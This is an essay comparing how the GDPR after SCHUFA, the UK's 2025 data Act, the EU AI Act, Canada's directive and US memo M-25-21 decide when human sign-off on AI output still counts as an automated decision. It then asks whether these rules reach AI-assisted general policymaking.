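Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read narrowly, the article wouldn't cover any decision that a human had signed. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency calculated a score for her. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could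 avoid the rule because it didn't make the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, such as the right to contest them, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. Courts haven't yet settled how much involvement is meaningful.

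The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those listed for certain uses in policing, migration, employment and public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption can cover a system that performs only a preparatory task, but never one that profiles people. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for listed uses until 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as machinery until 2 August 2028.

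The exemption for preparatory tasks is based on the assumption that preparation has little influence on the decision. This is reasonable for translating a form or filing documents, but harder to defend for summarising evidence. A summary of an asylum interview that omits an arrest could change the outcome. Whether such a tool qualifies for the exemption should depend on how officials use it as well as where it comes in the process.

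Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so a department can't avoid its duties by calling a system decision support. Federal departments that use such technology for administrative decisions must assess its impact and publish the result. For decisions with a high impact, a person must make the final decision.

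The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact if a human oversees it. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects and keep monitoring them.

If a benefits officer approves 98 of every 100 AI recommendations without opening the file, the officer has still made all 100 decisions under the formal test. The rules differ in what they consider besides the officer's signature.

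| Rule | Likely treatment of the benefits officer's decisions | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | Automated, because the officer draws strongly on the output | Causal |
| UK Act of 2025 | Automated, unless the officer's involvement was meaningful | Reasons |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | No exemption, because the output materially influences the outcome | Causal, with exemptions by type of task |
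| Canada's directive | Covered, because the system assists the officer | None of the three |
| M-25-21 | High-impact, because the output is a principal basis | Causal |

"Principal basis" is a stricter causal test than "materially influencing". If an AI summary is one of ten documents that an official relies on equally, it may influence the result without being its main basis. None of the rules sets a percentage, so agencies can argue that their tools fall below the threshold.

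### General policy

The GDPR and the British Act wouldn't apply to a minister's choice of an age limit for energy drinks, because it isn't a decision about an identified person based on their data. This is true even if the minister follows AI-drafted recommendations nine times in ten and so closely resembles the lender in *SCHUFA*. Policy drafting isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. Canada's directive covers administrative decisions that affect "legal rights, privileges or interests", such as granting a permit, and a department could argue that drafting a general regulation falls outside it. Data protection law still covers any personal data in consultation responses, but it doesn't control how the minister uses a summary of them.

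M-25-21 comes closest to covering general policy, because its definition includes effects on health and safety as well as on individuals' rights. If the US Department of Transportation gave Gemini only a topic and adopted most of the resulting safety rule, there would be a good argument that the output was a principal basis for the rule. But the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, not a statute, so outsiders would find it hard to enforce in court.

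One reason to regulate individual decisions more strictly than policy work is that a person refused a loan or a benefit may have no other protection, whereas general policies go through consultation, parliamentary scrutiny and elections. Another is that applying all the duties to policy work could require an impact assessment every time an official asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph. But a mistake in a national rule affects far more people than a mistake in one person's file, and nobody can correct it by appealing their own case.

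For now, the main legal check on AI in general policy is older case law on what ministers must know, how they must consult and what reasons agencies must give. The protection it offers depends on the type of law the government chooses. If the health ministry introduces the age limit through regulations, a court can examine the brief and strike them down, but if Parliament passes the same limit in an Act, an English court can't strike it down on the ground that the minister relied on a bad AI summary.
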